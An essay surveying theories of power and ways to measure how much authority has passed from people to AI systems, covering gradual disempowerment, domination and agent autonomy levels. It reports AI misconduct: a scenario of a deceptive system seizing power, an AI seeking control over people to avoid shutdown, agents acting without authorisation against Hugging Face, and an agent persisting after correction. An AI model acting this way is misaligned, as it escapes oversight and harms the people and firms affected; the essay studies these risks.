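# Whether AI systems can hold power over human affairs, and how to measure how much has passed to them

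## Background: what it means for power to pass from people to AI systems

Governments, companies and armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to prepare, recommend and sometimes carry out decisions that people used to make by themselves. This raises the questions of whether power over human affairs can pass to such systems and how to tell how much has passed. Political theorists and economists developed most of the vocabulary needed to discuss these questions long before there were AI systems to apply it to.

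Suppose a city housing officer has two hundred applications for emergency rent support and money for forty. A model (here, a program that has learned from past applications to predict which new ones merit approval) has scored the applications and sorted them by score. The officer looks through a few near the top, then signs forty approvals and a hundred and sixty refusals. The law gives her the decision, her name is on the letters, and she could have overruled the model on any application. Yet it is unclear whether she or the model decided who would get support.

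One could say that she did, since nothing happened without her signature, or about as plausibly that the model did, since a different sorting would probably have sent the money to different households.

The model in this case only produces a list. An AI agent takes actions to pursue a goal. It plans steps, uses software tools such as a browser or a payment account, checks the results and continues. An agent in the housing office would send the letters and release the money itself, and the officer might or might not check its work afterwards.

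### Power over and power to

The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the classic definition of power in his 1957 essay *The Concept of Power*. A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise have done. In Dahl's example, a man who stands on a street corner and commands all drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, even though they all comply, because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who sends traffic left at a crossing where it normally goes straight does have power over the drivers.

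So the test is to compare what happened with what would have happened without A, which people often fail to do. Dahl imagines a corporation whose president announces new policies and gets immediate compliance from the top officials, but the head of sales had proposed every one of those policies to the president beforehand. Dahl uses the story to show that whoever exercises power has to act before the other person responds. Acting first isn't enough, though. If the president would have chosen the same policies unprompted, the head of sales had no more power over him than the man on the street corner has over the drivers. Likewise, the model produced its list before the housing officer signed it, but if she would have picked the same forty households from the files alone, the model had no power over her in Dahl's sense, however faithfully she followed it.

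(Dahl also turned the definition into a number, the difference between two probabilities. And he confined it to relations among people, including groups, offices and governments, mainly to keep the subject manageable. It therefore doesn't settle whether an AI system can stand in A's place.)

The other main sense of power is "power to", the capacity to bring about a range of outcomes one might want. This definition doesn't start from a B over whom power is held. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) traces this tradition from Thomas Hobbes to the contemporary theorist Peter Morriss. Morriss treats power as a disposition, which people have whether or not they ever use it. The capacity must also cover a range of outcomes. Somebody who gets what she wants because the system happens to supply it, and who would get nothing if she wanted something else,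 has luck rather than power, a distinction the political theorist Brian Barry drew.

Theorists disagree about how the two senses fit together. Some treat "power over", the capacity to impose one's will on others, as one variety of "power to". Others think the concepts are fundamentally different and should not be merged. *Power to and power over* (2012) argues that they are two aspects of a single concept, since "power to" also refers to relations among people. Measuring a shift of power probably doesn't require settling this dispute, but it does require both notions, because one can change without the other. If the housing officer stops reading files for five years, she may lose the ability to judge one. She would then have lost "power to" even if the model had never changed her decision.

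### Formal and real authority

In Dahl's corporation, one person has the right to decide, but another person's view prevails. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, developed a theory of how this happens. They distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. In their model, a superior can always overrule her subordinate. But if he knows much more about the options than she does and his aims are not too far from hers, it is rational for her to rubber-stamp his proposal, because she would risk picking something worse by choosing for herself.

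Let *q* be the probability that the superior finds out for herself what the options are worth, and *r* the probability that the subordinate does. Her judgement prevails in a share *q* of cases, and his proposal prevails in a share (1 − *q*)*r*, when he is informed and she isn't. As an invented example, suppose an officer works through one file in twenty independently, and a model gives a usable recommendation 98 per cent of the time. The model's recommendation then prevails in 0.95 × 0.98, or about 93 per cent, of cases, although the officer keeps the formal right to decide every one.

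The better informed the subordinate is, the less she gains by looking into a case herself. Suppose her best option is worth *B* to her and the subordinate's favourite is worth α*B* on average, where α, between 0 and 1, measures how well their aims match. If the subordinate is informed with probability *r*, she gains (1 − α*r*)*B* by checking. With α at 0.9, that is 55 per cent of *B* when he is informed half the time, but only about 12 per cent when he is informed 98 per cent of the time. Checking still takes the same effort, so she does less of it, and *q* falls.

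Real authority in this sense still differs from power over someone. In the simplest version of the model, α is the probability that both parties prefer the same option. With the figures above, the recommendation determines the outcome in 93 per cent of cases, but in only about 9 per cent does that outcome differ from what a fully informed officer would have chosen. Anyone who quotes either figure as "the model's power" needs to justify choosing it over the other.

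Aghion and Tirole list circumstances that shift real authority to subordinates. One is overload, which leaves a superior little time to learn about any one matter. Another is urgency. They mention company directors and outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept a document if they became involved only when it arrived. An officer who first sees the files after the model has sorted them is in much the same position. A superior may also know better but let small matters pass to keep a reputation for not meddling. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from rubber-stamping, though an outsider who sees only the signatures couldn't tell the difference.

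Part of the theory doesn't obviously apply to machines. Much of the paper is about initiative. A subordinate works harder to find good projects if he expects to get his way, but a scoring model has no career to advance. Still, the explanation of rubber-stamping requires only that the subordinate has information the superior lacks and that their aims are similar enough, and a model can meet both conditions.

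### Delegation, seizure and substitution

People can lose real authority in at least three ways, and those arguing about AI often switch between them without saying so.

People may delegate power to AI systems. A ministry or bank, for example, decides that a system will do a certain job, and can say when and why it made that decision. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that drew on 272 experts, lists the delegation of key decisions first in its definition of lost human agency. Delegation needn't be lasting, though. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the term "permanent disempowerment" only for cases where people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it, which excludes dependence and temporary handovers.

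AI systems may seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which a system with aims its developers never intended acts abruptly to secure a decisive advantage, perhaps after a period of deception. This scenario and deliberate misuse have motivated most of the work on existential risk from AI. The seizure would be a transfer in the plainest sense, since people would lose power and an identifiable system would gain it.

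People may instead lose power through many small substitutions of AI for people, none of which anybody would call a transfer of power. Kulveit and colleagues quote an earlier account by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, who describe companies that automate to operate faster and then prefer to trade with other automated companies, because those close deals faster too. The people responsible for each step may be able to defend it, even though nobody chose the combined result. It isn't clear that anything has to end up holding the power that people lose this way, so "disempowerment" is a better word for it than "takeover".

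Delegation, seizure and substitution leave different kinds of evidence. Delegation usually leaves a contract or an order, and a seizure would sooner or later be an observable event. Substitution appears as a gradual change in statistics, which can be detected only if someone has been collecting them.

### The argument from participation

Kulveit and colleagues make the fullest case for taking substitution seriously. They begin by observing that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well, but that nothing guarantees this. People keep these systems serving them partly by explicit means, such as votes, strikes and boycotts. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that most of people's influence is implicit, and exists because the systems can't run without them. In the United States, household spending makes up around 70 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP), and payment for labour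 has made up around 60 per cent for over a century. States have needed taxpayers and soldiers, and police officers who might refuse an order. Even vicious ideologies have needed living adherents, which has put some limit on the harm they could do to those adherents.

As AI systems take over the work, people's implicit hold weakens. Part of their explicit hold weakens too, because a strike is little threat when nobody needs the strikers' work. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which rely more on revenue from sources such as oil than on taxes, as existing governments that depend less on their citizens and can act more independently of them. Competition adds to the pressure to replace people, because firms and governments that insist on human involvement lose ground to rivals that don't.

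The result becomes harder to contain if a social system already rewards something bad for people, as media markets reward addictive content, because AI systems may pursue the reward more effectively than people did. It also becomes harder to contain because social systems affect one another. For example, government support for citizens who have lost their wages relieves their poverty but leaves them dependent on a government that no longer relies on their taxes. At the end of the sequence, people can't command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps not even enough to survive.

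This could happen without any AI system wanting power, so making every system obedient wouldn't by itself prevent it. But the argument is a prediction, and some of its steps are weaker than others. It depends most on the claim that institutions have treated people decently more because they needed them than because of law, habit or conscience. Rentier states are some evidence for that claim, but pensioners seem to be some evidence against it, since most of them neither work nor fight and rich democracies still look after them. A defender could reply that pensioners vote, and that they live in societies that still depend on other people's labour. The steady labour share doesn't support either side, though it does mean that one of the most obvious economic indicators was showing no sign of the predicted loss.

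*Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, lists other doubts, including that advanced AI systems might help people solve the problem, or that systems which aren't scheming are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The organisation says it is very uncertain how likely the scenarios are. Owning the machines seems a weaker guarantee that people will stay in charge than is commonly claimed. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

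### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment, and how bad the outcome would be depends on which occurs. Under relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth, and may grow richer, while their share of influence shrinks. Under absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a nominally rich economy, because AI systems outbid them for land and energy or because markets no longer maintain the supply chains that keep them alive.

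The same split applies to the state. In the relative case, elections continue and politicians ostensibly make the decisions, but they turn to AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar end state, in which people keep their votes and formal authority after actual power has moved elsewhere. In the absolute case, citizens live under rules they can't understand without a machine's help, and the state treats human involvement as a security risk.

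Relative disempowerment is the difficult kind to detect because people's welfare would improve while their power declined. Incomes rise, services improve and crime may fall, so a government watching those figures would be reassured. A measure of welfare therefore can't substitute for a measure of power.

### The missing measure

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, an April 2026 study for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux wrote that "no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking this erosion". They proposed some based on which groups of decision-makers can settle an outcome. The worry is that the loss of human agency may be hard to reverse by the time it is obvious. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control of armed forces might shrink in steps too subtle for anyone to notice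 before the authority has gone, and calls for a formal framework that defines the problem clearly.

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking, among other things, the amount of money that AI systems spend unsupervised, the complexity of legislation, and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make. Measuring that fraction requires being able to tell who made a decision, which nobody could do for the forty households. Counting how often people follow a system's advice wouldn't show how much power they have lost. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, warns that deferring to an AI system is not in itself a sign of disempowerment. An officer may follow a good model because it helps her do what she was already trying to do, and Kulveit and colleagues list the difference between that kind of help and the displacement of human influence as an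 open research question.

One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* imagined people handing more and more decisions to the same few tools, and concluded that the companies that own the tools would gain the influence. On that view, the housing officer is deferring to whoever built the model, or to whichever colleague in the finance department chose what it should predict, rather than to the model itself.

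## Deciding whether an AI system holds power or only carries someone else's

Some power has passed from people to the model if the housing officer is deferring to the model itself, but if she is deferring to whoever built it, the model has no more power than the envelope that carries her refusal letter. Anyone measuring how much power has passed to AI systems has to choose between these descriptions early, because the choice determines whether to look for the power in the system or in the people who built it.

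### Instruments and agents

The view closest to common sense is that only agents with purposes have power, and that a model is an instrument of its owner. The best argument for this view is that the outcome depends more on the purpose people give a model than on which model they use. If the city switched to a competitor's model that did the same job from the same records, most of the same households would probably get the money. If the finance department instead asked for a model that predicts who will repay rent arrears, the list might look very different. The view is also useful in practice because it stops officials from blaming "the algorithm" for a policy they chose.

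The owner's purpose rarely determines an AI system's whole output. Two competent models given the same job can each put a different borderline household in fortieth place, and no one's purpose explains the difference.

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat agency as a matter of degree. They list seven capacities: representing one's surroundings, pursuing goals, estimating what each available action is worth, choosing among actions, planning, learning from results, and doing all of this without outside control. A robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room has a little of this, while a speck of dust has none. Current AI agents have much more, but people still set most of their goals, and the agents' freedom extends only to sub-goals and plans. On this account the instrument view is roughly right about ends and less right about means. (A passenger gives a driverless taxi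 its destination, but the taxi chooses the streets, which matters to whoever lives on them.)

A more radical version of the instrument view denies that machines can have goals at all. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, reports an objection based on the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that computers don't "give a damn". On this view, a system must care how things turn out to be goal-driven, and caring requires a body and a place in a social world. Bales thinks the objection should shift our views but doubts that it is decisive. Future systems might care in this sense, and it is unclear that a system must do so to be goal-driven in the sense that matters for power. A chess program, for example, can beat a person without caring whether it wins.

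On the rival view, power is a causal capacity and needs no inner life. Bales borrows one such definition from the researcher Joe Carlsmith, who defines power roughly as whatever helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives. Money is an example. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar view. It uses "entity" for anything that sets goals and "system" for whatever the entity uses to achieve them, and one thing can be both. A corporation can count as wanting to maximise shareholder value although it isn't conscious, and an AI system can count as an entity if its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed.

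One reason to accept the causal view is that a supplier who loses a contract because of an AI agent's choice is in the same position whether or not the agent has experiences. But causing effects can't be enough for power. An avalanche makes villagers leave homes they would otherwise have stayed in, and hardly anyone would say that it holds power over them in the political sense. Once the causal view also requires the effects to be organised around a goal, it is much closer to the instrument view, and the remaining disagreement is about how much goal-directedness is enough.

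### A fourth societal actor

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating some AI systems as a fourth societal actor, alongside people, the state and enterprises. Its criterion sets aside whether a system has an inner life. Something is an actor when others must organise their behaviour around its operations and treat its outputs as decisions that need a response, and can't easily bypass or override it. Markets and cultures don't qualify, however much they influence people, because neither is a bounded thing that produces identifiable decisions.

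They then sort power into five kinds, any of which an AI system might come to exercise.

| Kind of power | What it consists of | Forms it might take for AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Allocating or withholding money, labour and other resources | Autonomous procurement, markets in which AI agents trade |
| Epistemic | Controlling data and information systems, and so what counts as fact | Synthetic data, models that draw inferences about people |
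| Narrative | Influencing how people interpret facts, and what they think and do as a result | Ranking of news and posts, synthetic media, AI companions |
| Authoritative | Commanding on the basis of recognised legitimacy | Delegated decisions, reliance on a system's diagnoses |
| Physical | Using or restricting force, movement and access | Robots, software that controls machinery |

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues find that AI systems' power is most obvious today in its epistemic and narrative forms. They also expect epistemic power to contribute to the other kinds, since whoever controls information has an advantage in markets, policymaking and choosing military targets.

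An outsider can check this criterion by finding out whether a firm has rearranged its work around a system and what the firm would lose by ignoring the system's output. But the criterion seems too easy to pass as a test of who holds power. Drivers organise their behaviour around a traffic light, treat red as an instruction and can't override it, but the power belongs to the authority that sets the timing. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues list other qualities that would exclude the traffic light, including opacity and being deeply embedded in an institution, which describe how hard it is for people to understand or remove a system. These two qualities may be good evidence that people have lost power, but they are weaker evidence that the system has it.

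The criterion that a system be hard to bypass needs to specify for whom, as one of Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues' own cases shows. In 2020 the British government used an algorithm to grade students whose exams it had cancelled because of the pandemic. The algorithm marked down students from disadvantaged schools, and after a public outcry the government dropped it and went back to teachers' assessments. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues use the episode to argue that an AI system's legitimacy is borrowed and therefore fragile, because the system can't explain itself, apologise or promise to reform. But the government could evidently override the algorithm, while an individual student couldn't.

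### Corporations as a test case

Corporations are the most familiar non-human holders of power. According to Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues, people started treating companies as actors for practical reasons, rather than because they believed companies had souls. People were already bargaining with companies, regulating them and suing them, and legal personhood made this practical.

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit gave a stronger argument that a group can have judgements of its own, which can't simply be inferred from its members' judgements. Suppose three directors agree that their company should sign with a supplier if and only if the supplier is reliable and the price is fair. Anna thinks both conditions hold. Ben thinks the supplier is reliable but the price is unfair, and Carla thinks the reverse. A majority believes each condition holds, but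 only Anna would sign. If the board votes on each condition separately and applies the agreed rule to the results, the company signs a contract that two of its three directors oppose.

So the company's decision isn't just the sum of what its directors want, and we can say that a company made a decision without showing that it is conscious. This is good evidence against the view that only conscious beings can hold power, but much weaker evidence that AI systems hold it, because the comparison between companies and AI systems fails in several places.

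People carry out most of a company's decisions, and they can refuse, leak or resign. By law, a company can also own property and be held liable in court, whereas the money an AI agent spends belongs to somebody else. A company also has a fairly clear identity over time. Bales notes that it's unclear how to count AI systems, since what looks like many systems might be many copies of one. If a developer replaces the model behind a purchasing agent, it is hard to say whether the same holder of power is still in place. Anyone measuring the power of "the system" has to define what the system is, which a public register has mostly done already for companies.

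### Domination without interference

All of these views locate power in what a system does. Pettit's own theory of freedom, usually called republican after a tradition of political thought, implies that they miss something. On his definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make, even if it never uses that capacity. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces it to track the interests of the people affected, as they themselves judge those interests.

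*Digital Domination* (2025) illustrates this with a slave who behaves as his master wants because he expects the master to step in otherwise. The master controls the slave without interfering, so someone who measured power by counting interventions would wrongly conclude that the master had none.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies the idea to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people in virtually every domain. Much of the work on the dangers of such systems is about how to make them friendly, but Sparrow argues that even a friendly superintelligence would leave people in the position of pets, whose comfort depends on their owner's goodwill. Sparrow rejects the objection that its power wouldn't be arbitrary if it interfered only in people's interests, since a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. On this view, power is compatible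 with freedom only if the people subject to it can contest its use and, in the end, check it. Those who worry about superintelligence generally assume that it could thwart any attempt to check it.

The argument is less convincing when the system would never want to harm anyone. Sparrow maintains that people would still be dominated, because the system could harm them if it wanted to. He thinks only a system unable to act against human interests would leave people free, and he doubts that anyone could build one. He concedes that the case pushes republican intuitions to their limits. The argument then depends heavily on a thin distinction between a system that will never want to harm people and one that can't want to. It would also seem to make a benevolent god a master, which some readers will accept and others will take as a reason to reject the theory.

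Today, a bank's fraud-detection model can freeze a customer's account because the bank connected it to the accounts, and the bank can disconnect it. Pettit's test therefore identifies the bank as the dominating party. That would change if the bank could no longer disconnect the model in practice. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that a formal override isn't sufficient if nobody has the practical capacity to use it. Independent central banks are tolerable partly because legislators can change their mandates and occasionally do. The usual republican remedy for domination is to reform the institution, but it is unclear what to reform if the domination comes from a gap in ability.

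### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the word doesn't imply that AI's effects will be minor. They think an AI system's power, meaning its ability to change its environment, matters more than its intelligence. On this view, that power depends largely on what institutions allow the system to do. For example, a crude script with access to a payment account can empty it, which a brilliant model without access can't do.

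This view seems right about most existing systems, and it gives anyone measuring power something concrete to inspect, the permissions. *AI is Not Normal Technology* criticizes the view's reasoning about pace, objecting that gradual effects would not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies, let alone that it is a mere tool. That objection is fair, but it doesn't affect the point about permissions.

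The more serious worry is that institutions might hand nearly all their decisions to AI. *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reads Narayanan as expecting AI to take over most decision-making from chief executives such as Apple's Tim Cook, though its author worries about having misunderstood him. If normal technology looks like that, a company could give away most of its decisions without any system seizing them, and the result would depend on whether the company could take them back. Narayanan and Kapoor's later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, argues for making society more resilient instead of relying on extraordinary government measures. Their optimism therefore depends partly on investment in resilience that governments have so far been reluctant to make, for reasons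 the essay discusses.

### What the word "transfer" assumes

The phrase "transfer of power" suggests that power moves like money between bank accounts, where whatever leaves one arrives in the other. If it did, measuring either side would be enough. Bales examines this assumption as power's "dual nature", meaning that whenever one party gains power, another loses it.

He first separates three ways in which people could be disempowered. Domination, as he defines it, is illegitimate power over someone, because a basketball coach has power over players who have agreed to be coached but doesn't disempower them. Incapacitation is the loss of power to build a decent day-to-day life, for example by getting food and shelter or forming friendships. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that determine where civilisation goes. One can occur without another. For example,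 what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment would be disenfranchisement without much incapacitation.

Domination, or "power over", requires someone to be dominated, but one party can gain "power to" without another losing any. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer gets rich and can do more than before, and so can the patients. This distinction undermines an argument that Bales describes and rejects, which is that AI systems will gain power, that one party's gain is another's loss, and that people will therefore lose power. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money, technology and the like are useful for almost any goal. That is a reason to expect them to seek "power to", but one party's gain is necessarily another's loss only with "power over".

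A longer argument might still work. An AI system that wanted to achieve things could seek power over people to use their labour or to stop them from shutting it down. Bales points out that this requires a system of middling ability, because a weak system couldn't get such power, and a strong enough one might have little use for human labour and little to fear from human resistance. Force might also be a poor way for the system to get what it wanted, since people would resist, and trade often takes fewer resources than war.

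How much else people would lose depends on the scope of the system's goals. A stock-trading system that has to advise on one trade within a minute has little reason to seek control over society. A system that aims to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, has more reason to suppress even small interference and direct society's resources towards its aim. Bales thinks it is an open question whether systems will develop such open-ended goals, and he guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably.

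His analysis implies that people haven't necessarily lost ten units of power just because AI systems have gained ten. Bales also avoids the phrase "zero-sum" because gains and losses can cancel out only if they have a common unit, and nobody has shown that a firm's new ability to forecast demand and a clerk's lost say over orders are amounts of the same thing.

### Losing control when nobody gains it

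People can also lose power without anyone or anything else gaining it. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that aren't a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. This excludes travelling faster than light, which isn't attainable, sunrise, which would happen whatever anyone did, and winning the lottery, which no one can do reliably. Their definition is close to "power to", but it gives more weight to deciding what one wants, and it doesn't mention controlling anything or anyone else. They give the example of a farmer who can't cook, who will stay hungry however good his harvest is.

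On their account, being in control requires four things: the ability to set and revise goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which they call "requisite variety", a term from cybernetics; and goals that fit together well enough among the people and processes doing the work. An AI system can damage any of these without acquiring control itself.

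Their clearest example is a court that receives more AI-generated fake evidence than it can check. The judges lose some of their ability to establish facts. A litigant who submits a forgery may win a case, but neither he nor the software gains the ability that the judges lost. Counting the decisions that AI systems make would not reveal this loss, since the judges still make every decision.

The definition is very broad. A drought, a strike or a bad manager can stop a farmer from reliably achieving his goals. Chin and colleagues accept that people were losing control in their sense long before AI, so anyone who uses their account to measure AI's effect needs a baseline, an estimate of how well the court would establish facts without the flood of forgeries.

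### Four questions

None of these positions is a complete test, but each contains something a test should include. The combination below does not come from any single source above.

- Does the outcome vary with the system's output?
- Does some person steer that variation?
- Can someone revoke the system's role?
- Does the system pursue ends nobody gave it?

If the outcome would be the same whatever the system produced, the system has no power over it, just as Dahl's man who commands drivers to keep right has no power over them, because they would do so anyway. If the outcome does depend on the output, but a person can change the system and roughly predict how the output will respond, the system mostly carries that person's power. If nobody steers the system but somebody could realistically switch it off, it has power that can be taken back. If nobody can steer it or switch it off, people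 have lost power, though nothing may have gained it. A system that also pursues ends of its own holds power even by the standard of those who think only agents with purposes can.

Most real cases will get a partial answer to each question, and the answers will differ depending on whose position one considers.

If a lender refuses everyone with a credit score below 650, the outcome varies with the score. The lender steers the number of refusals, since it can raise the cut-off to 680 and predict fairly well how many more applicants it will refuse. It probably can't say why one applicant got 649 and another 651, so nobody steers at that level of detail. The lender can stop using the score, although this is harder if its investors and regulators expect one, but an applicant can't opt out. Because the score has no ends, it carries power that belongs mainly to the lender and to the company that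 designed it, along with some variation in individual cases that nobody decides. In Pettit's terms, the lender is the one that dominates the applicant.

Suppose a manufacturer gives an AI agent a budget and tells it to keep the factory stocked with packaging at the lowest cost. The purchasing manager sets the budget and approves a list of suppliers, but the agent chooses among them and may favour firms whose online catalogues are easier for software to read, a preference no one at the company asked for or noticed. The manager has the formal authority throughout, but the agent has much of the real authority over the choice of supplier. In the first month, the company can easily revoke the agent's role. After three years, it may have dismissed its buyers and signed contracts that nobody on the staff understands, so it could still override the agent, but doing so would stop production.

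It is harder to judge whether this agent pursues ends nobody gave it, because the answer depends on Chai and Railton's distinction between goals and sub-goals. Stockpiling cardboard before a price rise is a sub-goal that serves the manager's aim. If the agent kept stockpiling when it no longer saved money, even after the manager had corrected its instructions, that would be some evidence that it had an end of its own, but a software fault could produce the same pattern. More likely, the company has lent the agent a good deal of power and is gradually losing the ability to take it back.

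In July 2026, AI agents run by the developer OpenAI acted without authorisation against Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents' actions changed the outcome, since Hugging Face had to deal with something that would not otherwise have happened. No one with authority over the agents had approved those actions, so people steered them only in the weak sense of having built and instructed the agents. OpenAI could shut the agents down but Hugging Face could not, and shutting an agent down afterwards doesn't undo what it has done. While they were acting, the agents came closer than the credit score or the purchasing agent to exercising power that no person was directing.

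An AI agent that takes a forbidden step may still be pursuing a goal that somebody gave it, just as an employee can break the law to meet a sales target. Deciding whether the goal was the agent's own requires evidence about what it was trying to achieve, which outsiders can get only if the company involved investigates and publishes its findings. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* warns that the European Union's duty to report such incidents has key limitations and that similar incidents could go unreported. A count of publicly known cases would then be a lower bound on how often AI systems act outside anyone's direction.

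## Choosing which decisions to count and what to compare them with

Two analysts can study the same company, make no mistakes, and report very different figures for how much an AI system decides. Suppose the packaging manufacturer's purchasing agent places 990 orders worth £1,000 each in a year, while the managers sign 10 contracts worth £400,000 each. The agent makes 99 per cent of the purchasing decisions but accounts for only about 20 per cent of the spending (£990,000 of £4.99 million). An analyst can't tell from the company's records which figure better describes the agent's power. That depends on what they count as a decision, how much weight they give each one, and what they compare the result with.

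### What counts as one decision

Each of the 990 orders is a single act. The orders follow a policy of buying from an approved list at the lowest cost, and that policy serves the managers' goal of making packaging cheap rather than, say, recyclable. The agent has nearly all the power over purchasing if the analyst counts acts, but none if the analyst counts policies or goals, because the managers set both.

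Ignoring the acts would also be a mistake. If the agent favours suppliers whose catalogues are easy for software to read, that is in effect a policy, but the analyst could find it only by looking at several hundred orders together.

A single act can also be the wrong unit to count because its meaning depends on other acts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information a person needs to judge an agent's action may not be in the action itself. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent looks up the data, another prepares a transaction and a third sends it. None of the three can carry out the whole transaction alone, so a list of what each agent can do wouldn't include the whole transaction.

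Analysts can't always choose which unit to count. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic studied how its customers use agents, but it couldn't reliably link their separate requests into sessions. It instead sampled 998,481 individual tool calls, such as one edit to a file, and about 73 per cent of them appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. This percentage doesn't measure the share of agents, tasks or decisions that people supervise, because a programming agent that edits files 500 times contributes as many calls as a hundred agents that each settle an insurance claim in five calls. Anthropic warns that its sample overrepresents deployments with many steps.

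### How much each decision should weigh

Weighting by money has one clear advantage over counting: the result doesn't depend on how people divide the work. If the managers split each of their contracts into 400 orders of £1,000, the agent's share by value would stay the same, but its share by count would fall from 99 per cent to about 20 per cent, although nobody had gained or lost any power.

A decision's monetary value is also a poor guide to its importance. A £1,000 rent payment may determine whether a household keeps its home, while a £400,000 cardboard contract may make little difference to anyone outside the firm. An analyst could instead weight decisions by how many people they affect or how hard they are to undo. Hsu and colleagues grade agents' actions mainly by reversibility, from reading records, through drafting documents, to releasing funds and changing access to a system. On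 this scale alone, an agent that reads files without supervision ranks as less risky than an assistant that prepares a bank transfer for someone to approve with one click.

In Anthropic's sample, only 0.8 per cent of tool calls appeared irreversible, but that is about 8,000 calls, any of which might matter more than a thousand edits to a file. People had some involvement in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on highly complex ones, so an average that gave more weight to complex work would show less human involvement.

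It is better to score the stakes of a decision separately from the system's independence because, as *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out, whether someone can undo an action depends on the action and not on who authorised it. A combined score could be the same for an agent that sorts emails alone and one that moves money under close supervision, even though the two cases need different remedies.

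### Three baselines

The analyst also needs to say what would have happened without the system. Suppose that before the manufacturer bought its agent, the buyers properly considered 290 of the 990 orders and repeated the previous year's order without thinking for the other 700. The company has since dismissed most of the buyers. Nobody considers any of the orders now, and the remaining staff could properly consider only 100 if someone switched the agent off tomorrow.

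| Baseline | Orders a person would properly consider | Loss attributed to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The company before adoption | 290 | 290 |
| Today's staff without the agent | 100 | 100 |
| An ideal in which a person weighs every order | 990 | 990 |

Using today's staff as the baseline comes closest to Dahl's test, since it isolates what the system changes now. But this baseline falls as staff are dismissed or lose skill. If the remaining staff could not consider any orders, the measured loss would be zero, even though the company would depend on the agent completely. Comparing the company with its own past avoids that problem, but it also attributes to the agent everything else that changed in the meantime, such as dismissals of buyers that a new director might have made anyway.

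*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) mathematically models a person who takes advice from an AI system, and uses a separate comparison for each party. The person's loss is the gap between what they could have attained at the start and what they attain as events actually unfold. The system's power is how far it can move the world from the course the person would have followed by default, and any acceptable measure of this power must be zero if the system's messages have no effect. This approach seems right for institutions too. An analyst can compare the agent with today's staff to measure its influence, and compare the present with the company's past to measure what people have lost, as long as they don't treat the two results as the same quantity.

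The ideal baseline mostly causes confusion. In the manufacturer's case, it counts 700 orders as decisions the agent took from people, although nobody was thinking about those orders before the agent arrived. The same problem arises for whole societies. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes disempowerment as already happening whenever people lose influence over the systems they participate in. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if Kulveit and colleagues misjudge how well institutions were aligned with people beforehand, everything that follows in their framework needs to be re-examined. An ideal can still be a good standard for criticising an institution, but the institution's distance from it doesn't measure what AI did.

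### Stated and actual autonomy

All of these calculations assume that the analyst can tell which decisions the system made. To show which ones it made, companies usually point to how they set the system up. Engineers have graded automation this way for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea vehicles remotely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels for AI agents, defined by the role left to the user.

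| Level | User's role | Who does the work | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on request | Controls the whole workflow |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks | Can edit the agent's work or take it over |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, and asks for expertise and preferences | Can request changes, but may be unable to take over |
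| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or reaches a consequential action | Can approve or refuse |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything | Can read the logs and use an emergency off-switch |

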